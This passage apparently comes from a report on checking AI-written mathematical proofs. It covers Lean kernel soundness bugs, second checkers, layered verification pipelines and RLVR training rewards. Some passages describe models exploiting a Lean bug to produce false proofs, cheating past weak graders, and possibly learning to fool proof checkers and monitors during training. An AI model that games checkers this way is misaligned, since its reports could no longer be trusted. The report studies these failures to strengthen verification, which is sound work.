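| Search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With 128 attempts per problem, the placeholder accounted for 44% of the apparent successes from independent attempts and 43% of those from search. Search therefore produced more false proofs mainly because it produced more apparent proofs overall. Excluding the false proofs reduced search's advantage from 26 extra problems to 15.

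These false proofs used a known bug in old versions of Lean that let one tactic leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. Vamshi and Yang ran Lean 4.15.0, and version 4.20.0 fixed the bug, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. The bug had already affected at least three of the proofs that DeepSeek's developers claimed when they released the model. The other two models produced no such proofs on any of the four tests, and DeepSeek's model produced them only on PutnamBench. So 43% is not a typical rate either, but the audit found all the false proofs with only one extra command per proof.

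Some recent tests of AI provers include the stricter checks from the start. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, tells models in advance that it will recompile their proofs with strict settings, list the axioms and replay each proof in a fresh kernel.

### The Collatz file and other kernel bugs

All these checks depend on the kernel. A soundness bug is one that lets the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, and therefore of any statement.

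The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The code contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

The supposed disproof exploited a soundness bug, so it is not evidence for or against the conjecture. skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account of the case by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

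The kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions of new types. De Moura describes this as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that translates such code for the kernel performs the missing check. But a program inside a Lean file can skip that part and send a definition directly to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could also get a false proof past comparator, because replaying a proof in the same faulty kernel repeats the mistake.

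It was one of many soundness bugs found within a few months. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin had found another with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A false proof could exploit that bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, so comparator would have caught the proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including these two. Of the five, two affected comparator when it relied on Lean's kernel alone.

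Eleven days later, version 4.33.1 fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after testing Lean with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and the third was in the software that manages Lean's memory. Only deliberately constructed input triggers them, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), so they matter only to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust.

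Other proof assistants have had similar problems. In early 2026, people using Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that soundness bugs have also turned up in Isabelle and many other systems. People are probably finding more of these bugs now because AI has made them easier to look for. The recent discoveries don't show that kernels have become less reliable, since many of these bugs could have gone unnoticed for years.

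### What a second checker adds

A second checker helps only to the extent that its bugs differ from those of the first, just as votes among models help less when the models make the same errors. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the Collatz file, though their bugs were different. nanoda checked the part of the definition that Lean's kernel overlooked, but it had a bug elsewhere, and the file contained an expression that triggered both bugs. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file.

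Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested another explanation, that models had just become good enough to find this kind of bug.

The table shows how two other checkers handled four of the bugs in Lean. A dash means the release notes do not mention the checker.

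| Bug in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check in definitions of new types (Collatz) | Did not have it, but an older version had an unrelated bug | Had the same bug |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the same false proof | Probably did not have it |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier ones | Rejected both false proofs | – |
| Memory error when a counter overflowed | Did not have it | – |

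lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had adapted that part of its code from Lean's kernel. But separate authorship does not guarantee different mistakes. nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean in the case of the faulty proposition test, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports, although it is an independent program in another language. Programmers who implement the same rules can overlook the same unusual case.

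How much the second checker adds also depends on whether someone is trying to fool it. An honest author with a mistaken proof would have to trigger a bug in both programs by accident, which is extremely unlikely. An attacker can look for one bug in each program and combine them, as in the Collatz file. If an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a usable bug in any one program, the chance of fooling both is 1% if the errors are independent and 3.7% if their correlation is 0.3. Even at 3.7%, the second checker would stop most of the attacks that fool the first.

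Checkers that people or models write for a single project need more scrutiny than a kernel, because few others have tested them. Gusev and Bernal Neira had agents build a program that finds limits on the best solutions to optimization problems and produces certificates for a separate checker. The agents first reported certified limits for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. Once repaired, the checker accepted only 188 of the 269. None of the rejected limits turned out to be false, but their certificates had not proved them.

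### How much these bugs should lower trust

Lean's developers fixed the bugs and added checks that would catch related ones. The kernel now verifies some rules that it generates and used to accept without checking. Breitner has written a new checker, lean-inductive-models, which catches the two false proofs that exploited the order-dependent comparisons. The organization that develops Lean has also promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers, according to the Lean Language Reference.

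These cases should only slightly lower trust in an ordinary proof by an honest author, or in a model's proof that uses standard tactics and contains no code that sends definitions directly to the kernel. The Collatz bug and the three that Selsam reported all needed input that nobody would write by accident. The checker kiota accepts all of Mathlib, the library that most proofs use, so a false theorem there would have to rely on a bug that kiota shares with Lean's kernel, or on a different bug in each.

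Mismatches between the code and the claim are still much more common than kernel bugs, as with the October papers whose Lean code left out the main theorem. In the two studies of cheating, a weak grader and a missing warning let the models cheat without a kernel bug.

Audits may need more caution when a strong model has a reason to get its proof accepted. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that models will learn to exploit a proof checker if training rewards them for passing it, and that a model able to fool both the kernel and its monitors could probably fool many people too. In December 2025, Rute wrote that exploits of Lean's quirks had been rare. Hulin and Selsam have since shown that models can find soundness bugs when asked. An audit should no longer assume that a model couldn't use such a bug unprompted to fake a proof, although their work doesn't show that one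 would.

Using current versions of both Lean and the independent checker removes the known bugs and takes little effort. For example, the copy of OpenAI's ten proofs that *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* examined dates from 2 August and specifies Lean 4.32.0, which still had the July bugs. Nothing suggests that any of the ten proofs relies on them, and anyone with a suitable computer can check by exporting the proofs and replaying them in a corrected kernel, without reading the mathematics.

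## Layered pipelines and their measured error rates

No single check covers every kind of error in an AI-written result, and the most thorough checks can take days. A pipeline combines several checks so that the fast ones remove most of the bad claims before the slow ones run. How much this helps depends on how often each check errs and whether the checks err on the same claims.

### Stages, rules and records

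The table gives one reasonable design for AI-written proofs, with the cheapest tests near the top.

| Stage | Reject the claim if | Send it back if | Pass it on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the exact claim | – | Its wording has two readings, and one could be true while the other is false | A person has approved a reading |
| Run code | An exact test confirms a counterexample | The program crashes or tests the wrong property | The tests find no error |
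| Have models review the proof | – | A reviewer finds a specific error or gap | No objection holds up |
| Write the formal statement | – | It differs from the approved claim | A person has compared the two |
| Prove it in Lean | An audited proof shows that it is false | The prover stays stuck | The proof passes an audit |

Only code execution and Lean proofs can lead to rejection, because only they can show that a claim is false. Even a disproof in Lean is a reason to recheck the formal statement, because several statements that provers disproved turned out to be bad translations.

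A prover that stays stuck is also a reason to recheck the statement. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a formalization of statistical learning theory, reports that an AI agent reviewed its own work several times without catching three false formal statements. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples to the statements.

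*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes rules to stop a claim from changing between stages. The pipeline freezes the list of claims before any tool runs. An AI model then writes each tool's input from that list, never from another tool's code, because copying would spread one misreading to every tool. The model then translates each input back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", and compares it with the claim.

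One of their two test claims was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded value. The system tested both the exact and the rounded versions. Lean and the Wolfram Language, which Mathematica uses, refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one. MATLAB, a program for numerical and symbolic calculation, found the value at x = 1 but could not prove that it was the maximum, so the system recorded its result as inconclusive. The system left a person to choose which version was intended.

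A good record lists what each check established and what nobody has checked. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a pipeline that is translating the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large reference work, into Lean. At each stage, formulas that do not pass are listed with the reason. So far, the pipeline has stated 1,326 of the 8,833 formulas in Lean and fully proved 1,142 of them, but only 641 of the statements have passed the checks for faithfulness to the source. Calling all the proved formulas "verified" would therefore hide the fact that at least 501 of the proofs are for statements that may not match the source.

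### How much confidence each check adds

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claims are true. A quick check passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. A strict check passes 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The table follows the claims through both checks, assuming that passing one check does not change a true claim's chance of passing the other.

| | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
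|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After the quick check | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| After the strict check, if errors are independent | 243 | 7 | 97% |
| After the strict check, if it passes half the remaining false claims | 243 | 70 | 78% |

The same calculation works with odds, the number of true claims for each false one:

```
new odds = old odds × (pass rate of true claims / pass rate of false claims)
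```

The odds that a claim is true start at 300/700, or 0.43. The quick check multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and an independent strict check multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 = 18, giving about 35 true claims for each false one. A later check's effect depends on its pass rate among claims that survived the earlier checks. If the strict check passes half the false claims that reach it, it multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

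Half of the 140 surviving false claims is 70, which is 10% of the original 700. A check that passed only 5% of those 700 would let through at most 35, and at least 87% of the claims that passed would then be true. The 78% case can arise when the 5% rate came from a different set of claims, with mistakes that were easier to spot. This is a realistic danger because test sets often contain easier mathematics than the claims people want to check.

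Error rates can depend heavily on problem difficulty. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang had one model write both solutions to MATH-500 problems and the code to check them. Errors in the solutions carried over into the checks, and the false acceptance rate was 13.8% overall, rising from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest.

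They then had a model from a different family, shown only the problem, write a small program that takes a proposed answer and returns pass or fail. After further filtering, the system accepted an answer only if several such programs agreed. It accepted 171 of 498 answers. All 171 were correct, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. On newer competitions, which the model writing the solutions could not have seen in training, the system accepted only 3% to 12% of answers. These were also correct, but 12% of the 125 problems in the largest set is only 15 answers.

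Repeating a check does not add a new layer if it repeats the same mistakes. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the ordinary model reviewers repeatedly approved some of the same invalid proofs across three separate trials. Tools that work in different ways should share fewer errors, but Eigner and colleagues treat this as an assumption. They cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs written independently by different people still tended to fail on the same inputs. In Eigner and colleagues' system, one AI model writes the inputs for all three tools, so it could misread a claim the same way three times.

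Running the cheaper check first saves money without changing which claims pass both. If the quick check costs $1 per claim and the strict one $100, running the quick check first costs $1,000 for all 1,000 claims plus $41,000 for the 410 that pass it, or $42,000 in total. The opposite order costs about $100,300.

With more layers, a pipeline also rejects more true claims. The two checks in the example wrongly reject 57 of the 300 true claims, and a third with the same 90% pass rate would bring the loss to about 81. Sending a failed claim back for repair can recover some of these, but an AI system that keeps revising a false claim also gets more chances to get it past the check.

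### Errors that only one check caught

The pipeline that Mei and Douglas built uses three checks on each formal statement:

- In the semantic check, one AI model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the comments, and a third model call compares that translation with the original.
- The numerical check turns the statement into a program and evaluates it at sample points. For an equation, it compares the two sides.
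- The vacuity check looks for theorems that are true for an empty reason. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

A statement has to pass every check that applies to it. The table compares this rule with a single judgment by GPT-5.5 on three sets of statements that people had labeled as correct or incorrect.

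| Test set | Incorrect among accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Incorrect among accepted, three checks | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged, three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions (471 statements) | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation (351, graduate level) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet (367, undergraduate level) | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

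The three checks let through fewer errors but flagged many more correct statements. Part of the improvement is just greater strictness, since any method can reduce its false acceptances by rejecting more. Strictness does not explain all of it. LeanScorer, an earlier method that has a model grade each component of a statement, flagged even more of the correct special-function statements (54.4%), yet 10.8% of the statements it accepted were incorrect. The special-function set somewhat favors the new pipeline because it comes from the project for which Mei and Douglas developed their checks.

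As with model reviews of proofs, the share of accepted statements that are wrong depends on how many were wrong to begin with. In the special-function set, 289 statements (61%) were incorrect, and the three checks accepted five of them, or 1.7%. If only 10% of 1,000 similar statements were incorrect, the same error rates would result in about two incorrect statements being accepted, or 0.4% of all accepted statements. But the pipeline would also flag about 400 correct statements, which someone would have to review.

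Two examples show why the numerical and vacuity checks are useful. One theorem describes the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The book lists the zeros by distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase along the list. No list of all the zeros in the relevant region can satisfy that, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and the theorem was vacuously true. The statement passed the semantic check and all the methods used for comparison, and the proof compiled, so only the vacuity check caught the mistake.

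In the other example, the Lean translation was faithful but the original claim was false. The claim was that for every suitable function f there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z in the unit disk, the first m + 1 terms of the Taylor series of f(z)/f(0) differ from 1 by at most C|z|ᵐ⁺¹. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the terms are 1 + z, so the difference is |z|, which is larger than C|z|² for nonzero z close enough to 0. Only the numerical check flagged this claim. Having a model compare the two statements would not have revealed the error, because they matched.

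In Beyond Compilation, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the data set labeled correct, and experts found real defects in all 41. The check is much less useful for statements that a program cannot easily evaluate. It flagged only 12 of 617 statements from research-level formalization projects. The semantic check flagged 367 of the 617, but experts considered 143 of those flags false alarms.

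### The Ramanujan Challenge

The largest test of a pipeline on research-level proofs comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026. Sorani and colleagues released eight formulas for mathematical constants that they had proved but not previously published, along with two open conjectures. They asked for AI-assisted proofs and received 228 submissions, totaling 4,802 pages of written mathematics and more than a million lines of code.

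The first problem was to prove that

```
−42 + 396/(−1047 + 38400/(−4340 + …)) = 6/(3 − π)
```

where simple polynomials give the numbers in the continued fraction. Stopping at −4340 gives −42.3751, which already matches the right side to four decimal places. It is therefore easy to believe the formula, but a proof has to show that the continued fraction converges to exactly this value.

Sorani and colleagues rank the supporting evidence on what they call a "trust spectrum". Numerical tests are at the bottom, symbolic derivations in a computer algebra system are in the middle, and formal proofs in Lean are at the top. Their pipeline then works in four steps:

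1. Scripts run the Python code and build the Lean code. They record whether it works, what it prints, and whether the Lean code contains `sorry` or extra axioms.
2. One AI agent summarizes the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material, so a claim in the text cannot influence the reading of the code.
3. An agent compares the two summaries and lists conflicts, such as code that only tests numbers where the proof needs an exact identity.
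4. A person or a model reads the submission with these reports and grades the written proof and the code separately as correct, partial, or having major issues.

Sorani and colleagues analyzed 137 submissions to the eight proved problems, after removing older versions and submissions that did not address a particular problem. Human reviewers graded 54 of the written proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 as having major issues. The code did worse, with 25 submissions having correct code, 65 partial code and 30 seriously flawed code.

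Sorani and colleagues classified each submission by the weakest kind of evidence it relied on. Written proofs were correct in 6% of the submissions that relied on numerical checks, 52% of those with symbolic verification and 38% of those with formal verification. The 17 submissions without any code had the highest share of correct proofs, but 15 of them came from two people. A submission's place on the trust spectrum was therefore a poor guide to the quality of its written proof.

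Incomplete Lean code was a much clearer warning sign. No code that used `sorry`, extra axioms or similar devices was graded correct, and only 11% of the accompanying written proofs were. Among the other submissions with Lean, reviewers graded 58% of the code and 49% of the written proofs correct. A simple search for these devices could therefore help reviewers decide which submissions to read first, even when they are judging the written proof.

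One of the two open conjectures, a formula for π² involving an integral from knot theory, received a correct and complete Lean proof. Reviewers found only partial results on the other.

### What the pipeline changed in the grading

Sorani and colleagues also tested whether the pipeline makes AI graders better. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each graded all 137 submissions once with the summaries and once without. Each model wrote its own summaries, and their cost came out of its budget for the verdict, so the total budget was the same with or without summaries. The table combines the results from all three models.

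| | Without pipeline | With pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Code: agreement with human grade | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Code: wrongly graded correct, as a share of all code verdicts | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Written proofs: agreement with human grade | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Written proofs: wrongly graded correct, as a share of all proof verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Correct written proofs given a lower grade | 28.4% | 35.8% |

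The pipeline helped the models grade code. Without it, they agreed with the human reviewers 54.2% of the time, the same rate as if they had graded every program "partial". Agreement rose for all three models, with the largest gain for Haiku, from 59.2% to 71.7%. With the pipeline, the models still accepted about 15% of the code that the reviewers had found incomplete or wrong, down from about 30% without it.

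For written proofs, the pipeline mainly made the graders stricter. Over the 411 verdicts, they accepted 9 fewer flawed proofs but downgraded 12 more correct ones. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose only from 80% to 84%. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if accepting a flawed proof is harmful. However, telling a model to be stricter might have had a similar effect, which the study did not test.

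Sorani and colleagues did not remove parts of the pipeline one at a time, so the improvement on code could have come from the test runs, from reviewing text and code separately, or from reading the submission once before grading it.

The human grades are also uncertain, partly because only one person graded each part of a submission. The reviewers of written proofs and non-Lean code saw AI-written summaries and used OpenAI's Codex as an assistant, which could have made their grades more similar to those of AI graders who used the same kind of summary. Participants were self-selected, and many submitted several solutions and self-reported their tools. Differences between types of evidence may therefore partly reflect who used each type.

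### From a search to a formal proof

A pipeline can also connect discovery to proof. In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported a chain of three Google DeepMind systems for the finite-field Kakeya problem. The problem is to find the smallest Kakeya set, which is a set of points that contains a line in every direction. The coordinates are the whole numbers modulo a prime p, so three-dimensional space has only p³ points.

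AlphaEvolve searched for a construction that works for many primes. To discourage it from fitting a single case, the researchers had it write a program that takes a prime as input, and scored the program by the average relative size of its sets over many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it found three-dimensional Kakeya sets of size

```
p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8
```

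For p = 5 the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and a direct count also gives 53. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an error of unknown size proportional to p, so the improvement was small.

Deep Think, a reasoning system, derived the formula from AlphaEvolve's program and wrote a proof. The formula passed the researchers' spot checks against computed sizes. AlphaProof then turned the written proof into a Lean proof. Each later system addressed a limitation of the one before it. AlphaEvolve could test only particular primes, and Deep Think could make mistakes that nobody would notice without a formal check.

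The chain already broke down in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a construction and Deep Think wrote a proof, but the proof used elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. The elliptic curves also left an error term of order p^1.5 in the size formula, which ruled out spot checks. Both automatic checks were unavailable for this harder mathematics, where a mistake was more likely, so the researchers checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

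Georgiev and colleagues say that full chains of this kind are possible only in rare cases. The three-dimensional proof was long but fairly elementary, and everything it needed was already in Mathlib. Provers have improved a lot since then, so a current system might well manage the four-dimensional case.

### Pipelines that end in Lean

Two pipelines from early 2026 start with a written solution and end with a Lean proof, but for different purposes. *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions* (Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that checks whether a given solution is correct, so the Lean proof has to follow the solution's steps. The pipeline prompts a model to write its solution as a chain of small lemmas, each with explicit premises and one conclusion, and a script checks this structure. A second model translates each lemma into Lean, a third tries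 to prove it, and another script links the lemmas together. If any part fails, the pipeline rejects the solution and reports where it stopped.

An early test used 200 solutions to fairly easy problems, of which 50 were correct and well explained. The other 150 included solutions with mistakes, solutions with small false statements that the researchers had inserted, bare answers, and correct solutions attached to the wrong problem. A Qwen model used as a judge accepted all 50 good solutions and 85 of the bad ones, so only 37% of the solutions it accepted were good. The pipeline accepted 43 good solutions and no bad ones, and it accepted the other seven good solutions when a person helped with the translation. Because the test included only 150 bad solutions, the pipeline's actual rate of accepting bad solutions could still be up to about 2%.

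On 150 MATH-500 problems chosen because Lean could handle them, 98.4% of the solutions the final pipeline accepted were correct, but it accepted only 61% of all correct solutions. Its false acceptances came mainly from problems that were too easy. On a set of ten very simple problems, only 82% of accepted solutions were correct, because Lean could sometimes prove the answer without using the solution, and such a proof provided no evidence about the solution's reasoning.

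The pipeline cannot handle geometry, most higher mathematics, or solutions that do not split into easy lemmas. It used small models with at most eight billion parameters, so a current version would probably reject fewer good solutions.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research problems, where the main question is whether the theorem is true. An informal agent, Rethlas, writes a proof and has a second agent review it. A formal agent, Archon, then turns the proof into Lean and may take a different route if it finds a better one.

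In 2014, D. D. Anderson asked whether a property of rings called weak quasi-completeness implies a stronger one, quasi-completeness. Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes, using a little-known theorem that it had located with a search engine for mathematical statements. Archon then took about 80 hours, more than 100 times as long, to write 19,448 lines of Lean. People's only contributions were downloading paywalled papers and reviewing the final statement. The finished proof passed an audit with comparator.

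The formal stage found gaps that the AI reviewer had missed. For example, the written proof asserted that two structures were equivalent without showing that the map between them never sends two different elements to the same place, and Archon supplied the missing argument. Archon also wrongly assumed that a certain set was countable, and later had to rebuild a large part of the proof. That error might have gone unnoticed in a written proof.

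Rethlas's reviewer made a more serious mistake on a problem about algebraic groups. It accepted a proof that cited a theorem from a survey article, but the survey's version of the theorem did not include a fact the proof needed. The right theorem was in a book that Rethlas could not access. Ju and colleagues found the faulty citation and judged the proof otherwise correct. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the problem because it would have required proving the missing fact.

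The table compares what each part of these pipelines caught.

| Pipeline | Caught by code or model review | Caught by the formal stage | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sazonova and colleagues | Solutions without the required structure | Bad solutions, including ones with small inserted errors | Translation problems that blocked good solutions |
| Ju and colleagues | Errors in drafts, which the reviewer returned for repair | Missing steps in a proof the reviewer had accepted | A citation that did not support the proof |
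| Mei and Douglas | False formulas and mistranslations | Hypotheses that contradict each other | False alarms and unclear sources |

Ju and colleagues also used Archon on two of the ten First Proof problems, starting from proofs by OpenAI. They chose these two partly because Mathlib already covered most of the background. The runs took 50 and 30 hours and cost about $1,200 and $750, respectively. A mathematician checked progress for roughly 20 minutes a day, gave one hint, and spent about five minutes per problem on the final statement. In all three projects the starting proof was essentially right, so the projects show that a formal stage can repair gaps, but not how reliably it rejects a proof that is beyond repair.

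### What nobody has measured yet

No published study has taken a large set of research claims with known answers through every stage from code to an audited formal proof. The Ramanujan Challenge measured AI grading of finished submissions. Sazonova and colleagues measured a complete pipeline, but on competition problems. Mei and Douglas tested formal statements but did not measure errors in the proofs. Eigner and colleagues ran part of their design on two claims and explicitly describe this as a demonstration.

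The most important missing figure is how often a later check passes false claims that an earlier check has passed. Measuring it means running every check on every test claim, even those an earlier check rejected. This requires many flawed proofs. If a model reviewer passes 20% of them, 1,500 flawed proofs leave 300 for the next check. If that check stops all 300, its true pass rate for such proofs is probably below 1%. The Ramanujan Challenge, the largest collection so far, had only 83 written proofs that were not fully correct.

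Researchers can make more test cases by inserting errors into correct proofs, as Sazonova and colleagues did. Inserted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, because the mistakes a model makes while attempting a correct proof tend to look plausible. A better source would be the proofs that real pipelines accepted and experts later rejected, such as the 137 fundamentally flawed solutions to Erdős problems.

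Another gap is how much human work these pipelines still require. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that making proof checking effortless does not reduce the total burden of verification but moves it to questions that need qualified readers, such as whether a formal statement means what it should. This argument is too pessimistic when a person can replace weeks of reading with five minutes on a short statement, as in the First Proof projects. It is more convincing for a pipeline that flags 45% of correct statements. Mei and Douglas have AI auditors handle the simpler cases, but they do not report how many hours experts still spend. A useful comparison would give experts the same batch of claims with and without a pipeline, and record the errors they miss and the time they spend.

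## Using proof and code checks to train models

Developers also use code checks and Lean to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, a deterministic program checks each attempt, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. The program may compare a final answer with a known one, run code on test cases, or compile a proof. If the program accepts a wrong attempt, training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

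Most of the studies below use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1 each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt that passed has an advantage of 1.73, and each that failed has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

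A proof assistant works well as a source of training rewards. In each round of training for *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that such a pass/fail reward raised another small prover's score on a set of competition problems from 63.1% to 68.4%. Lean can also supply rewards for individual proof steps, called tactics, as in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which assumes that no later step can fix a proof after its first error.

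### Rewarding the most common answer

RLVR normally needs a known answer, or label, for every problem. One way to avoid needing labels is to reward whichever attempts match the most common answer. Suppose seven of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and the eighth is right. The wrong answer then has an advantage of 0.38 and the right one has −2.65, so training makes the right answer less likely. Once all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, every advantage is 0 and the reward can't correct the model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

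*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 training steps on science questions, a small model had learned to answer 0 to every question. In one attempt, its working reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it still gave 0 as its final answer. All the attempts earned the full reward because they agreed with each other.

Training on votes often works nearly as well as training on labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many problems, and less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own adjustment. Wrong votes on different problems mostly cancel out, unless they push the model in the same direction. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the correct rewards. When they chose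 which rewards to reverse at random, the expected direction of the adjustment did not change. When they chose by a rule based on length, the direction had a cosine of only 0.29 with the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

They also trained a model with four billion parameters for 20 steps. Its accuracy on single attempts at MATH-500 rose by 24 points with votes and 26 with labels. But the accuracy of its most common answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared to 84.5% with labels. Training on votes therefore mainly made the model give its usual answer more consistently. Twenty steps may also be too few for the kind of collapse that occurred in the other model after 846 steps.

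### How JURY-RL combines votes with proofs

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use a vote to choose an answer but let Lean decide whether it earns a reward. Training on a problem goes as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A second model translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement, and a third checks that the translation is faithful.
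3. A prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement in Lean.
4. If it succeeds, attempts with the candidate answer earn 1 and the others earn 0.
5. If it fails, a fallback formula sets the rewards.

Checking only one answer per problem keeps the cost down. The full reward is:

```
If Lean accepts a proof:
    1                     for attempts with the candidate answer
    0                     for the others
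If not:
    cα² − cα              for attempts with the candidate answer
    cα² + α(z − average z)   for the others
```

Here α is the share of attempts that gave the candidate answer, and c is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. For an attempt with a different answer, z is the share of the other non-candidate attempts that gave the same answer as it did. The fallback rewards always add up to zero. Giving every attempt 0 would teach the model nothing, and rewarding the candidate would reinforce a consensus answer that nobody has proved.

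If seven attempts agree, one dissents and Lean finds no proof, the fallback, which doesn't use z, gives the majority answer (the candidate) a reward of −0.0011 and the dissenter 0.0077. GRPO rescales these to −0.38 and 2.65, so training favors the dissenter, the exact opposite of what a majority vote would do. This helps if the consensus is wrong but hurts if the prover has merely failed to prove a correct answer.

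The effect is different when the dissenters disagree with each other. In an example from Chen and colleagues, four attempts give the candidate answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. With c = 0.01, their rewards are −0.0025, 0.086 and −0.248 respectively. Almost all the penalty falls on the lone answer because the fallback is in effect another vote among the dissenters. Nobody has shown that the lone answer is wrong.

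### What JURY-RL achieved

Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 competition problems. The table gives their average percentage scores across five mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC, another school competition.

| Model | Before training | Votes | Another model as judge | JURY-RL | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
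| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 48.4 |

Training with JURY-RL worked better than training on votes for all three models and about as well as training on labels. With the largest model, JURY-RL scored lower than labels on both AIME tests, with 13.8% against 18.3% on the 2024 test and 7.5% against 11.3% on the 2025 test. In another comparison in the paper, it scored slightly higher than labels for every model. Across nine tests, including programming and general knowledge, JURY-RL and labels were within 0.4 points of each other.

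JURY-RL also kept the models' answers more varied. With 4 to 16 attempts per problem, depending on the test, Qwen2.5-7B found at least one right answer 64.0% of the time after JURY-RL, 62.5% after training on labels and 61.5% after training on votes. The gaps were larger for the two smaller models.

The fallback formula's contribution is less clear. It scored 1.3 points higher on average than giving every attempt 0 when no proof was found, but another comparison suggests that results vary a lot between runs. That comparison tested a version in which the candidate earned the reward even without a proof, so Lean's verdict made no difference and the reward was identical to a plain vote. Yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2% on the nine tests with this version and 41.4% with a plain vote. Unless the two runs differed in some way the paper does not mention, a gain of 1.3 points could easily be chance.

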